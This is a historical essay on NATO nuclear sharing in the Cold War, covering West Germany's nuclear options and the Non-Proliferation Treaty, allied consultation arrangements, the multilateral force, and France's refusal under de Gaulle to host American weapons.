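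French nuclear spending rose steeply. The draft budget for 1960 gave atomic work 42 billion old francs out of 1,650 billion, or 2.5 per cent, according to *French Arms Budget Rise*, a newspaper report in Papers Past. In May 1963 Pierre Messmer, the armed forces minister, put the strike force at just under 13 per cent of the military budget and said it would not pass 25 per cent by 1970. These figures may not cover the same things, and the CIA's *The French Nuclear Strike Force Program* (1963) suggested that by American accounting the force was perhaps twice as expensive as Messmer said. Even so, the agency thought the French economy could probably support the force if growth continued and inflation stayed low.

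West Germany could afford a bomb if France could, since its economy was at least as large. By NATO's definition, France spent 6.9 per cent of its national product on defence in 1963 and West Germany 6.1 per cent. Deciding what else to give up was harder. Coudé du Foresto feared that France was sacrificing its conventional forces, and he considered leaving the nuclear shield to others under treaties, though he remarked that signatories did not always observe these very faithfully. West Germany had even less room to cut its army, because the allies had agreed to its rearmament to get German divisions at the front.

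Cost is a much better explanation for Belgium or the Netherlands. Even a small arsenal needs reactors or an enrichment plant, a design laboratory and a test site, so much of the expense of a bomb is the same whatever the size of the country. France planned to spend 6.7 billion francs on nuclear materials alone between 1965 and 1970.

### What West Germany paid in 1963

It is hard to put a price on hosting, even for a single year. Messmer's figure for the French strike force, 13 per cent of an 18.5-billion-franc budget, comes to 2.4 billion francs. That was a little under $500 million at the CIA's exchange rate, or nearly $1 billion if the CIA's suspicion was right. For West Germany, the clearest figure concerns American troops rather than nuclear weapons. The troops were spending about $675 million a year there, which drained American gold reserves, and Washington wanted Bonn to "offset"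 every dollar by buying American arms. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018) gives the fullest account of these negotiations. The United States was therefore asking its most important host for more each year than France said it was spending on its strike force.

But West Germany often paid late, and it received weapons for its money, though it complained that some were outdated. The offset was also meant to cover the cost of six American divisions, which would have defended France too, though France paid no offset. The comparison leaves out West German spending on aircraft, crews, storage sites and outer guards for the nuclear mission, and American spending on the warheads and the soldiers who kept them. The locks themselves were cheap. The widest of Kennedy's five programmes had an estimated total cost of $23.4 million, about a twentieth of Messmer's figure for a single year.

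The French plans give a rough idea of how much a host saved if it would otherwise have built its own bomb. Nuclear materials and warheads made up 15.6 billion of the 27.4 billion francs planned for 1965–70, and an ally that used American warheads did not have to pay for either. It still had to buy aircraft, but it could also use those in a conventional war. Most hosts probably would not have built a bomb, however, so for them this was not a real saving.

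Saving money was therefore a good reason for small allies to accept American weapons, but only a convenience for West Germany. *Stuck Onshore* (2024), an article on why American forces stayed in Europe, argues that the risk of a preventive Soviet attack on West Germany if it grew too strong did more to keep the European allies from becoming an independent counterweight to the Soviet Union than limited resources or a wish to save money by relying on American protection. For a West German nuclear program, that risk would have been greatest before the bomb was finished.

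### The promise of 1954

West Germany had limited its own nuclear options before NATO adopted the plan for American stockpiles. In the autumn of 1954, at conferences in London and Paris, the Western powers agreed to end the occupation and bring the country into NATO, and Adenauer promised not to produce nuclear weapons. Lutsch's *The Persistent Legacy* connects this non-nuclear status with West Germany's effort to recover most of its sovereignty and gain security through its new alliances. The occupying powers had great leverage because the West German government wanted sovereignty, and they probably would not have granted it without some such promise.

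The promise covered only production on West German soil, so it did not stop Bonn from receiving weapons from an ally or helping to make them elsewhere. Adenauer also told Kennedy that it was binding only while circumstances remained unchanged, and claimed that Dulles had agreed. In a 1962 study, the State Department could not confirm that Dulles had said so, and it doubted the legal argument.

### The French-Italian-German project

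In July 1956 the *New York Times* reported that the chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to cut the army by a third. The report alarmed Adenauer, although Eisenhower was privately sure that he could not take divisions out of Europe. That autumn Adenauer wrote that American troops would leave Germany within three or four years, and he moved Strauss from the ministry of atomic affairs to the ministry of defence.

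France then secretly offered to develop and produce nuclear warheads with West Germany. Krieger (1995), in *The Germans and the Nuclear Question*, dates the offer to about a year before NATO's decision of December 1957, and thinks it might have led to a European nuclear force under French leadership. By that December, France, West Germany and Italy had quietly begun to work together. West Germany could join without breaking its promise as long as the production took place abroad. The three countries did not intend the project to undermine NATO. Adenauer still wanted American protection, and soon afterwards he privately asked Washington for "the most modern and effective weapons".

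De Gaulle ended the project in June 1958, shortly after he returned to power. American officials knew that the three governments were working together but not how far the work involved nuclear weapons, so they can hardly have forced it to stop. Eisenhower would probably not have tried very hard anyway. The Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*, a collection of declassified records, notes that he did not object to a West German bomb, on the principle of "one main enemy at a time".

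These dates suggest that American pressure was not the original reason for hosting the weapons. West Germany accepted the plan for American-controlled weapons in the same month that it began work on a European alternative, when Eisenhower was president and might have tolerated a German bomb. American pressure became serious only under Kennedy, after the weapons were already in West Germany. That pressure may help explain why West Germany kept relying on them.

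### Troops, gold and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In September 1962 Kennedy told Peter Thorneycroft, the British defence minister, that if West Germany started a nuclear weapons programme, the United States would have to reconsider keeping forces in Europe and "might even have to 'haul out'". Those troops were his strongest means of pressure, since West Germans saw them as the proof of American protection.

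Lanoszka argues that allies start thinking about their own bombs when they expect American troops to leave, so a threat to withdraw the troops might produce what it was supposed to prevent. The quarrel over offsets suggests that American pressure had other limits. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told his West German counterpart that the United States could not bear the gold drain unless Bonn paid, while insisting that he was making no threats. In the first year of the 1964 agreement, Bonn paid $267 million of a promised $1.14 billion. A government that could delay payments for American arms had some ability to resist American pressure. But money was scarce, and giving up a bomb it did not have would have been a smaller immediate sacrifice for Bonn than paying.

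The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union used a broader instrument, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons that joined it promised never to acquire them. West Germany was one of its main targets. The National Security Archive's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), an American background paper for Adenauer's funeral, described the Germans as reluctant to give up atomic weapons forever without progress towards reunification. It predicted "tremendous" international pressure on Bonn to sign.

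Some West German conservatives hated the treaty and called it "a Versailles of cosmic dimension". Bonn used the resistance to bargain. The superpowers let inspectors from Euratom, the Western European nuclear agency, enforce the treaty's controls, which eased West German fears of Soviet industrial spying. They also limited the treaty's initial term to twenty-five years. Washington separately accepted that a future federal European force could have nuclear weapons if Britain or France belonged to it. Chancellor Willy Brandt's new government signed in November 1969, and the Bundestag ratified the treaty in 1975.

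Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, American bombs could stay in host countries because the United States kept control of them in peacetime. Washington had already dropped its plan for a jointly owned NATO force. A host could once see American custody as a step toward more control over nuclear weapons, but the treaty left it no lawful way to gain that control short of withdrawing or joining a European federation that did not exist.

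### Did West Germany want a bomb?

Scholars disagree about how far American pressure produced this result, and about whether West Germany seriously wanted nuclear weapons. In *A Constructed Peace* (1999), the historian Marc Trachtenberg treats West Germany's nuclear status as a central issue of the Cold War in Europe. Working from diplomatic records, he argues that Khrushchev began the Berlin crisis of 1958 because he feared that West Germany would get nuclear weapons. He also thinks that the Americans intervened in West German politics in 1963, after Chancellor Adenauer had signed a treaty of friendship with France, to get a more compliant chancellor.

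Lanoszka finds the argument about Khrushchev persuasive but not the one about Adenauer, who had already agreed after the 1961 election to step down in exchange for a coalition. Lahti (2009), in *Security Cooperation as a Way to Stop the Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, admires Trachtenberg's study but thinks it overstates the importance of Germany's nuclear status. In any case, records of what other governments feared are better evidence of those governments' thinking than of Bonn's plans.

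Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) makes the strongest claim for pressure. He argues that a threatened ally can never be sure its protector will stay loyal, so a promise of protection alone will not keep it from wanting a bomb. The protector must also threaten to leave if the ally builds one, and promise to stay if it does not. The threat works best on an ally that depends heavily on its protector's army, as West Germany did.

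Gerzhoy's most striking evidence is a conversation of February 1968. Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, told Rainer Barzel, a leading West German conservative, that if Bonn refused the treaty and built its own weapons, it would tear the alliance apart and West Germany might well be destroyed. Gerzhoy also cites Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger, who criticized the treaty in early 1967 but was privately reassuring the Americans later that year. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, is convinced that Bonn wanted nuclear weapons and that American threats and assurances together made it back down. But he asks why an ally would begin such a programme if it could foresee the threats, and suggests that Washington had no reputation for punishing proliferators until the 1970s.

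The evidence that Rostow's threat worked is fairly weak. Barzel seems to have left it out of his report to Kiesinger, who never signed the treaty. Lanoszka also thinks West German leaders had already decided not to build the national arsenal Rostow was warning against. Jonas Schneider challenged Gerzhoy's account in a published exchange, *Correspondence* (2016). Lanoszka writes that Schneider and Lahti both point out that the Johnson administration had chosen "patience, explanation and friendly persuasion" over harsher methods. Kiesinger may have attacked the treaty in public partly to get better terms.

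Krieger doubts that West Germany had any real prospect of its own bomb to give up. He writes that the West Germans "never aimed at and never could have aimed at" an arsenal of their own, and that their only real option was a force to which the other NATO members consented. He argues mainly from West Germany's circumstances, but American reporting at the time supports him. In July 1962 the embassy in Bonn found no deliberate intention to start a weapons programme, though it thought some leaders kept the possibility in mind. An intelligence estimate of June 1963 found no sign of plans for an independent weapon. But Bollfrass, in *Strategic Gossip*, recounts how senior French officials told the British in March 1969 that West Germany was secretly working on plutonium. This was a rumour, and France had its own reasons to keep Germany non-nuclear.

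The scholars are partly arguing about different things. There is little evidence that West Germany wanted a national arsenal, but good evidence that it wanted to keep the option of having nuclear weapons, preferably within a European force. It joined the French project, resisted renouncing nuclear weapons permanently and built up a large civilian nuclear industry. In 1970 the political scientist George Quester estimated that within several years its power reactors could produce enough plutonium for 200 bombs a year.

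Pressure probably helped close that option, more through the prospect of standing alone than through any single threat. In 1968 Egon Bahr, Brandt's adviser, concluded that West Germany could not risk acting against its own allies. Kiesinger admitted the following year that Bonn could do nothing against a superpower and would have to sign. But West Germany signed only when Brandt wanted better relations with Eastern Europe, for which the treaty was a condition. According to an American document, an "absence of pressure" had reduced emotional resistance in Germany.

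### Do guarantees and stationed weapons prevent proliferation?

West Germany is a single, peculiar case, but political scientists have also studied more generally whether protection keeps allies from seeking the bomb. Bleek and Lorber's *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) combined statistics on many countries with a study of South Korea, and found that guarantees significantly reduced the tendency to seek nuclear weapons. Dan Reiter's *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) compared three kinds of commitment. It found strong evidence that foreign nuclear weapons on a country's soil reduced its motives for proliferation, only very limited evidence that alliances did, and no evidence that foreign troops did.

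If Reiter is right, the bombs themselves restrained the hosts. This fits badly with Lanoszka's case studies, in which West Germany, South Korea and other allies watched American troops more closely than American warheads. The raw counts do not support the case for guarantees either. Miller cites Gerzhoy's count that twelve of the twenty-seven countries under American protection in the Cold War at least looked into getting a bomb. Monteiro and Debs (2014) conclude in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* that a weak state finds the bomb essential only if it lacks a firm guarantee. Miller objects that West Germany was interested in the bomb even though it had perhaps the firmest guarantee the United States ever gave.

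As with deterrence, causes are hard to establish because nuclear powers do not choose hosts at random. If they station weapons with the allies in most danger, and those allies are also the most tempted to build a bomb, a simple comparison of hosts with other countries understates how well the weapons discourage allies from building their own. The comparison overstates this effect if governments that have already decided against a bomb are the readiest to become hosts, while those that mean to build one refuse. France refused American warheads in 1959 and tested its own bomb in 1960, but the refusal did not cause the test, since France had started its programme years earlier. Reiter's theory allows for such refusals, because a country may turn down foreign weapons for fear of entrapment.

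Fuhrmann and Sechser's *Nuclear Strategy, Nonproliferation, and the Causes of Foreign Nuclear Deployments* makes one part of the problem look less serious. If nonproliferation was as minor a motive as they found, the United States was probably not choosing hosts because they were likely to proliferate. This finding does not explain why some countries agreed to be hosts.

Even an unbiased estimate of the effect would not show whether American pressure explains it. Hosts might build fewer bombs because American weapons reassure them or because Washington can now threaten to take those weapons away, and the data would look the same in either case.

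### Acceptance under pressure

Whether a bargain made under such pressure counts as acceptance depends partly on what the stronger side threatened. Threatening to withdraw protection that it was free not to give is different from threatening an attack. For West Germany there was little difference, since its leaders thought they could not survive alone. The 1954 promise is the most doubtful case, because the powers that wanted it were also occupying the country. Bonn signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 after delaying, winning concessions and changing government, so it is fair to call that reluctant consent.

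A country may keep to a bargain longer if it had its own reasons for accepting than if it was pressured. The United States pressed South Korea hard to stop its weapons work between 1974 and 1976. Yet Lanoszka reports that the work caused a new scare later in the decade, and that violations of nuclear safeguards continued into the early 1980s. West Germany signed the treaty for its own reasons and kept to it. When Germany reunited in 1990, it repeated its renunciation in the treaty that restored its full sovereignty, much as Adenauer had done in 1954. Two countries are too few to establish a rule, and these two differed in many other ways, including how many American troops they expected to keep.

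West Germany could also still change its mind. Lahti concludes that American protection was credible enough to leave the country a fairly satisfied client, even though Washington had limited ways to punish it. But Lahti finds that West Germany kept the ability to produce nuclear weapons, which the treaty permitted. American officials warned during the negotiations that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" and then withdraw, according to declassified records that the National Security Archive published as *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008).

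Doubts about the American nuclear umbrella have led Germans to consider a European alternative again, as Adenauer did when he thought the Americans were leaving. Engelsberg Ideas' *Germany's new old nuclear dilemma* describes a debate about nuclear arrangements with Britain and France, alongside large investments in long-range conventional missiles and missile defence. Washington would find it harder to stop the Germans now, because withdrawing troops leaves it with fewer that it can threaten to withdraw.

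## Access and influence as reasons for accepting

Hosting also gave allies benefits they could not easily get elsewhere. The United States taught their crews to handle nuclear weapons, shared some of its secrets with their planners, and let their ministers discuss how NATO might use the weapons. Perhaps the hosts thought these benefits were a fair return for leaving the final decision to an American president.

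### What the cooperation agreements gave

West Germany, the Netherlands, Turkey and Greece made agreements for cooperation with the United States in 1959, and Italy followed early in 1961. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Agreement for Cooperation for Mutual Defense Purposes with the Republic of France* (1961) records a hearing on a sixth agreement and gives its terms, which American officials called essentially the same as those of the other five.

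The United States promised its allies secret information to help them draw up defence plans, train people to use nuclear weapons and defend against them, judge what an enemy could do with its own, and develop aircraft and missiles that could carry American warheads. It also agreed to transfer equipment, but only for the system that carried the weapon. An ally could have the lugs and pylons that attached a bomb to an aircraft, their controls, and dummy bombs for practice, but not a warhead, any part of one, or the nuclear material to make one. American law also forbade any transfer that would significantly help an ally design or build its own warheads.

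Gerald Johnson, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, explained that allied air crews could do basic training with the aircraft they had, but could not finish it until the United States told them how to load a bomb, test it after loading and monitor it in flight. The United States also supplied some of the aircraft and missiles through military aid.

The United States could stop the flow of information at any time. Johnson agreed with Senator John Pastore that the American government alone would decide what to hand over and when. Pastore noted, however, that once an ally had information, Washington could not take it back. The ally needed permission to pass any of it to a third country and had to share, free of charge, any invention that resulted from it.

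The information was useful because an army that understood nuclear weapons could protect itself better whoever fired them, and its officers could follow NATO's planning discussions. But it cannot by itself explain why allies hosted American weapons, because France obtained the same terms for information in 1961 while refusing to store American weapons that it did not control. If hosts gained anything extra by offering their territory, it was probably a say in how the United States used the weapons.

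### Consent, consultation or a seat

In March 1954 Lester Pearson, Canada's foreign minister, suggested the slogan "No annihilation without consultation". Dulles told NATO's council the next month that the United States would consult its allies about using nuclear weapons, but that some emergencies would leave no time. Michaels (2022), in *No Annihilation Without Representation*, uses declassified records to follow the argument over the next three decades. By the end of 1968, the allies had obtained these main arrangements:

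| Arrangement | What it covered | What the ally obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1952 and 1958 | American weapons at British bases | A veto on paper, if circumstances allowed; a physical veto only over Thor missiles |
| Italy, 1962 | American weapons stored in Italy | A veto on paper, if circumstances allowed; a physical veto only over Jupiter missiles |
| Athens guidelines, 1962 | Use of nuclear weapons by NATO | A right to be asked, if time allowed |
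| Canada, 1963 and 1965 | Warheads for air defence and for Canadian forces | A veto on paper, except in emergencies |
| Nuclear Planning Group, 1966 | Policy in peacetime | A seat |
| "Special weight" rule, 1968 | NATO discussions about use | More attention to the views of hosts |
| West Germany, 1968 | Limited use of weapons based in West Germany | A right to be asked |

Italy's case shows how a host could bargain. In September 1961 the American embassy in Rome cabled that the Italians wanted a say in how many weapons the United States stored in Italy, and a "consent for use" agreement like the one that already covered the Jupiters (Department of State, 1961). Until then they had let weapons in under informal arrangements, accepted some at Aviano without giving even informal approval, and never asked how many there were.

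The Americans had replied that Italian officers took part in NATO's planning and that consultation on numbers would reduce General Norstad's flexibility. The ambassador admitted that these arguments had convinced no one. They had made the Italians suspect that the United States meant to store more weapons than Italy's defence required, and he warned that Italy could respond by restricting storage space. Norstad thought Washington could not legitimately refuse a consent agreement, though he preferred the word "consultation" to "agreement".

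Italy got stronger wording in its January 1962 text, which *A Nuclear Veto?* (Majnemer, 2025) reproduces. The text allows use of the weapons "only in agreement with" both governments. They would give their agreement "in light of circumstances at the time", which left Washington a way around this requirement in an emergency. Only the Jupiters had two physical keys, so for the other weapons in Italy, the Italians had to trust the Americans to honour the agreement.

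Norway, which did not host American weapons, had made a similar request in 1960. It asked that nobody use allied nuclear weapons against targets on Norwegian territory without its approval. Norstad replied that commanders would obtain approval "to the maximum practicable extent". The requests differed, since Norway was worried about targets and Italy about stores. But Italy, unlike Norway, had storage sites to bargain with, which suggests that hosting brought some influence.

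### Private promises

In December 1950 President Truman told Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, that he would not use the atomic bomb without consulting Britain unless the United States was under attack. Attlee asked for this in writing and Truman refused. American officials then tried to withdraw the promise, according to the National Security Archive's document collection *Consultation is Presidential Business* (2005). Britain got more say over the use of its own bases. A January 1952 communiqué made their use in an emergency "a matter for joint decision" in light of the circumstances.

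In 1958 the American and British governments worked out a secret procedure under which the president and the prime minister would confer by telephone if they could. If radar gave only a short warning, commanders could send bombers into the air, but the crews could not fly past a set line without further orders. British prime ministers asked to renew the understandings whenever either country changed its leader, and presidents from Kennedy onwards agreed.

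They were less willing to extend them. When Britain agreed to host American missile submarines in 1960, Harold Macmillan wanted a joint decision on any launch within 100 miles of British territory. Eisenhower agreed to this only for launches in territorial waters. In 1965 President Johnson accepted a joint decision on depth bombs that the United States would store in Britain for the Dutch navy, but American officials did not want the Dutch to know about the basic understanding with Britain.

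Canada made its demand in public. In January 1963, Pearson, then leader of the opposition, promised that a Canadian finger would be "on the safety catch". He became prime minister that spring and secured joint authorization, although his military objected that there would be no time for it with enemy bombers overhead. Because of the same worry, the detailed procedures of 1965 let the commander of the two countries' joint air defences act without Canadian approval in an emergency, such as a Soviet attack on North America. There would probably be few other occasions to fire an air-defence weapon, so the exception removed most of the veto.

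West Germany had huge stocks of American weapons on its soil, yet it got a weaker promise than Italy. In late 1967 it asked for a right of consent to limited, or "selective", nuclear use from its territory. In an exchange of letters in September 1968, Johnson and Kiesinger agreed that the United States would consult Bonn about such use, with a hot line for the purpose. The agreement gave Bonn no say in whether to wage all-out nuclear war.

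Bonn was also unsure how much of a veto it wanted. Michaels reports that West German officials preferred a quick decision, because delay would probably mean widespread destruction in the German interior. They also thought that giving several allies a veto would make the deterrent less credible.

Washington kept these promises as quiet as it could. Eisenhower's administration had seen "no point in whetting the appetite of other NATO countries". The British and the West Germans did not know of each other's understandings until 1969, when Helmut Schmidt, the new West German defence minister, mentioned his country's to his British counterpart, Denis Healey. A secret promise might reassure a chancellor, but it could do little to raise his country's standing in the alliance or to reassure his voters.

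### The Athens guidelines

By 1962 it was unclear who in NATO could authorize nuclear use. Some officials thought American commanders already had authority to fire if attacked, while the head of the West German armed forces believed Norstad needed the unanimous approval of NATO's council. Dirk Stikker, NATO's secretary general, proposed weighted voting or a small group of states that would decide for everyone, but the United States accepted neither.

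Ministers meeting in Athens that May settled for guidelines for three kinds of attack. If the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons first, the chance to consult would be "extremely limited". After a large conventional attack, the allies "anticipated" consultation. If an attack was more ambiguous but conventional forces could not hold it, the decision to use nuclear weapons would be "subject to prior consultation" in the council. Britain and the United States also promised to consult about nuclear use anywhere in the world if time permitted.

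The guidelines did not set out how any of this would work. General Maxwell Taylor, soon to be chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Kennedy two months later that nobody had officially defined the procedure for a council decision. When asked during a 1966 exercise what he did with requests to use nuclear weapons, Lemnitzer, by then NATO's supreme commander, said he put them on the secretary general's desk.

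Some governments may have been content with this vagueness. In the mid-1950s, Danish officials worried that if the public learned Denmark could influence a decision to use nuclear weapons, it would put strong pressure on them to prevent their use.

### The multilateral force

The multilateral force was an attempt to give the allies a share in the weapons themselves. Eisenhower and Norstad had imagined NATO as a nuclear power in its own right, and in 1960 officials considered putting 300 Polaris missiles under its council. Under Kennedy the idea became a fleet that the allies would own jointly, with sailors from several countries on each ship. Most of the vessels would be surface ships, which the Soviet Union could attack more easily than submarines.

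Nobody could work out who would give the order to fire. If the United States kept a veto, the fleet would fire only when Washington agreed, and an ally that feared abandonment would be no safer than before. If the United States gave up its veto, other governments could start a nuclear war against its wishes, which no president after Eisenhower was prepared to allow. If every member had a veto, any one of fifteen governments could stop the fleet from firing. Betts quotes the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who wrote in 1961 that joint control gave no assurance that a NATO force would respond or that American bombers would not.

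Majority voting did not solve the problem. In 1963 another strategist, Klaus Knorr, suggested that all fifteen members decide by consensus in peacetime and five of them by majority in war. Three countries without nuclear weapons could then have outvoted the United States and Britain. Norstad, who had just retired, proposed a council of the United States, Britain, France, West Germany and perhaps two rotating members. It would also vote by majority, but an outvoted member could withhold any nuclear forces it had not already committed to NATO. The United States could therefore have kept most of its arsenal out of a war, which was what the allies feared.

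Betts thinks the project lasted as long as it did because it let diplomats show that they took the allies' fears seriously while putting off a decision that would have exposed the plan's weakness. Johnson stopped pressing the allies to join at the end of 1964. The Soviet Union objected to any arrangement that brought West Germany closer to nuclear weapons, and the force became an obstacle to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the mid-1960s the alliance had given up on shared weapons and turned to shared planning.

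### The Nuclear Planning Group

NATO set up the Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966. Ministers and other representatives from Canada, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey, Britain and the United States first met in Washington the following April, according to NATO's anniversary booklet *Nuclear Planning Group*. All six countries besides the United States had American nuclear weapons on their soil. But members took turns at first, and almost every ally now belongs, so a country does not have to host weapons to get a seat.

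During the Cold War, the group dealt only with peacetime policy. In a war, NATO would have discussed nuclear use in its Defence Planning Committee, and the nuclear power concerned would have made the decision. The allies agreed in 1968 to give "special weight" to countries whose territory the weapons would be used on or from, and to those that supplied the warheads or the means of delivery. This gave hosts a stronger claim to be heard than other allies, but no formal veto.

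The smaller allies wanted a fixed procedure for consultation. Manlio Brosio, Stikker's successor, sent governments a questionnaire in 1968 about who would start consultations and how the nuclear powers would learn the allies' views. Every ally answered except the United States. Melvin Laird, the American defense secretary, told Brosio that detailed procedures might paralyse the alliance and tempt the Soviet Union to test it. According to an internal American paper from 1969, the United States did not have to consult NATO even about a formal request from the supreme commander until it had tentatively decided to grant the request. Donald Rumsfeld, then ambassador to NATO, told the allies in 1974 that consultation "does not have as an objective the development of a collective view".

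The allies did rehearse nuclear consultation. In a 1975 exercise, they gave the secretary general their views on a request for nuclear use, and he passed those views to the nuclear powers. A mock cabinet in London instructed the British ambassador. The West Germans complained that other governments had not sent senior people. An American review of the next exercise, in 1977, noted that players tended to skip the hard decisions involved in getting fifteen nations to go to war together.

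NATO's more recent statement that a nuclear mission needs the group's approval appears to give allies a much stronger right, but Majnemer doubts that it gives a veto to those without bombs on their soil. Some of these allies provide refuelling, reconnaissance or attacks on air defences for nuclear missions, but if they refused, the United States could use its own forces instead. A host country can do more, because it can ground its own pilots and try to close its airspace, though the Americans could still try to fly the bombs out.

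### The Jupiters in Turkey

The removal of the Jupiters from Turkey is the hardest case for the view that hosting brought influence. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet Union demanded that the United States withdraw them in return for the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba. On 27 October Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, privately told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would be gone within months, provided Moscow kept the bargain secret. The president had not asked Turkey. Michaels cites the crisis as an important example of NATO failing to consult at all.

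By the end of April 1963, the United States had removed its Jupiter missiles from Turkey and Italy. It told both governments that it was replacing obsolete missiles with Polaris submarines in the Mediterranean. This explanation was incomplete, but the Jupiters were obsolete, since they stood in the open and took time to fuel. Still, Turkey had valued them enough to object when American officials suggested cancelling the deployment in 1961, and the deployment went ahead.

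Turkey had a dual key to these missiles, which gave it more physical control than hosts had over most American weapons, but the key did not let it keep them. Turkey went on hosting other American weapons and took part in the first meeting of the Nuclear Planning Group. This does not show that it accepted the bargain, because Washington had hidden the bargain from it.

### Guidelines and new missiles

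The allies had more influence over doctrine. In 1969 NATO adopted provisional guidelines on how it might first use tactical nuclear weapons. One of the main ideas was that this first use should signal the alliance's resolve. Lutsch (2016), in *The Case for Nuclear Consultation with NATO*, describes the guidelines as a compromise the allies reached after serious disagreement, and as a core reason for front-line states, especially West Germany, to trust American protection.

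That year, Healey described the trade at a meeting of the Nuclear Planning Group. He said historians might wonder why countries on the front line left vital decisions to those farthest from the fighting. He thought they would keep doing so if they had been able to think the problem through in peacetime and agree in principle on what to do in an emergency. No participant stated the case for influence more clearly, but Healey came from a country with its own bomb and was guessing at the motives of countries without one.

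The missile decision of 1979 is better evidence, because the allies got the United States to do something it was reluctant to do. Lutsch writes that Britain and West Germany pressed Washington to station Pershing II and cruise missiles in Europe because these could reach targets in the Soviet Union, which battlefield weapons could not. West Germany could not fire the missiles itself, but it helped decide which weapons the United States would base its defence of Europe on. However, it had other sources of influence besides hosting, including its large army and economy.

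In March 1983, when the cruise missiles were about to arrive, British ministers discussed whether to insist on a dual key, which would have given Britain more control over them. They decided against it, thinking it would imply that Britain had lost confidence in the Americans and that Italy would then demand one too. They may also have needed a dual key less than their critics supposed. Crews were meant to drive the missiles to firing areas outside the base, which would require the host country's cooperation. A 1985 US Senate report called this "an effective potential veto".

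### Was it only symbolic?

On the decision to fire, the records support Betts's view of sharing as little more than symbolic. Michaels shows how much effort the allies put into consultation, but he does not find that it gave them control. He finds that NATO deliberately kept its procedures vague because a precise rule would have exposed the members' disagreements. He expects that this would have led to chaos in a war.

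Lutsch makes a better case for the other side, based on what the United States prepared in peacetime. Kamp (2025), in *Basics of a New Nuclear Strategy for NATO*, likewise notes that after years of discussion the alliance agreed on guidelines for use, rules for consultation and common ideas about targeting. None of this would have bound a president in a crisis, but most of the time, when there was no crisis, a government that could shape doctrine and deployments had more than a symbol. Betts's focus on who controls the weapons leaves out this influence.

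Influence explains some decisions to host better than others. Britain was promised a joint decision in 1952, two years before complete American weapons arrived. Italy had a consent clause for the Jupiters before it received them, and Canada settled joint authorization before it took warheads for its own forces. These governments could treat a say over the weapons as a condition of hosting. But Italy had accepted other American weapons years before it got a similar clause for them in 1962, and West Germany had been a host for more than a decade before Johnson promised to consult it. West Germany may have hoped for influence from the start, but the influence it obtained better explains why it remained a host than why it became one.

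## Why France refused

Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power in June 1958, would not let the United States store nuclear weapons in France unless France controlled them. He argued that a state that leaves its defence to others stops being sovereign, and that France could not count on any ally to risk its own destruction. Had he agreed, France could have had most of what the host countries had. NATO's plan for American stockpiles included France, many French officers wanted nuclear weapons, whoever made them, and American squadrons that needed warheads were already at French bases.

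### The bomb before de Gaulle

France was well on the way to a bomb when de Gaulle returned to power. He had helped to start the work in October 1945, when he led the provisional government and created an atomic energy commission with a military option in mind. The prime ministers of the Fourth Republic, which followed, kept that option open. In 1952 parliament approved a five-year nuclear plan and rejected an amendment that would have barred military use of the plutonium it would produce. At the end of 1954 Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France decided to create a weapons division inside the commission under a cover name, the Office of General Studies. He reportedly said that a country without the bomb was nothing in international negotiations.

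Two crises abroad increased French support for a national bomb. In 1954 the United States did not rescue French troops besieged at Dien Bien Phu, in Indochina. Two years later Britain and France attacked Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal, and the United States pressured them into stopping. French politicians concluded that the superpowers would limit what a smaller country could do. In April 1958 Félix Gaillard, one of the last prime ministers of the Fourth Republic, ordered preparations for a first series of nuclear tests.

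These governments saw no conflict between a French bomb and American ones. They argued strongly for nuclear sharing and authorized American warheads for French forces in Germany. De Gaulle inherited the bomb programme, but the decision to refuse nuclear weapons under American custody in France was largely his own.

### The memorandum of September 1958

De Gaulle first tried to change who made the West's decisions. In his *Lettre et mémorandum du général de Gaulle au général Eisenhower* (1958), which he also sent to Harold Macmillan, he complained that the allies shared the risks of Western policy but not the decisions. He pointed to recent crises in the Middle East and the Taiwan Strait. Both places were outside NATO's area, but a war in either could have spread to Europe. The United States had also lost its atomic monopoly. De Gaulle wrote that leaving the defence of the free world to Washington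 might have seemed reasonable when people expected that monopoly to last a long time.

He proposed a new organization with France as a direct member. It would make joint decisions on political questions affecting world security, draw up strategic plans, above all for the use of nuclear weapons, and carry them out if necessary. It could have separate commands under it for the Arctic, the Atlantic, the Pacific and the Indian Ocean. He wanted the United States, Britain and France to begin talks in Washington as soon as possible. Until they agreed, France would not expand its part in NATO, and it might demand a revision of the treaty.

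The plan was weak in principle because West Germany and Italy would have gone on storing American weapons without any share in the new body. Dulles had already warned de Gaulle that France would strain the alliance by placing itself above those two countries, and de Gaulle had replied that they did not seem to mind Britain's special position. He was therefore asking for an exception like Britain's, not proposing that every ally should control the weapons on its soil.

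Washington offered talks on the Far East and Africa among representatives of the three countries, but de Gaulle wanted much more. In *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Dillon to President Eisenhower*, Douglas Dillon admitted that the United States was "unwilling or unable to meet fully" the French requests. He feared that going further would make relations with other allies awkward. De Gaulle kept trying. In another *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Eisenhower*, in August 1960, he proposed that the three leaders meet that September to reorganize the alliance.

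### The storage dispute of 1959

In the same month as the memorandum, de Gaulle asked General Norstad whether there were American nuclear weapons in France and what part they would play in NATO's plans. Norstad refused to answer. De Gaulle was furious at the refusal, which was a clear example of what he was complaining about.

The war in Algeria further strained France's relations with the United States. France regarded Algeria as part of its territory and had sent much of its army there to fight the independence movement, the FLN. The United States had abstained in a United Nations vote on the war, and an American official had talked to a member of the FLN. In March 1959 de Gaulle withdrew France's Mediterranean fleet from NATO command. Norstad thought the ships had little military importance and took the withdrawal as retaliation over Algeria.

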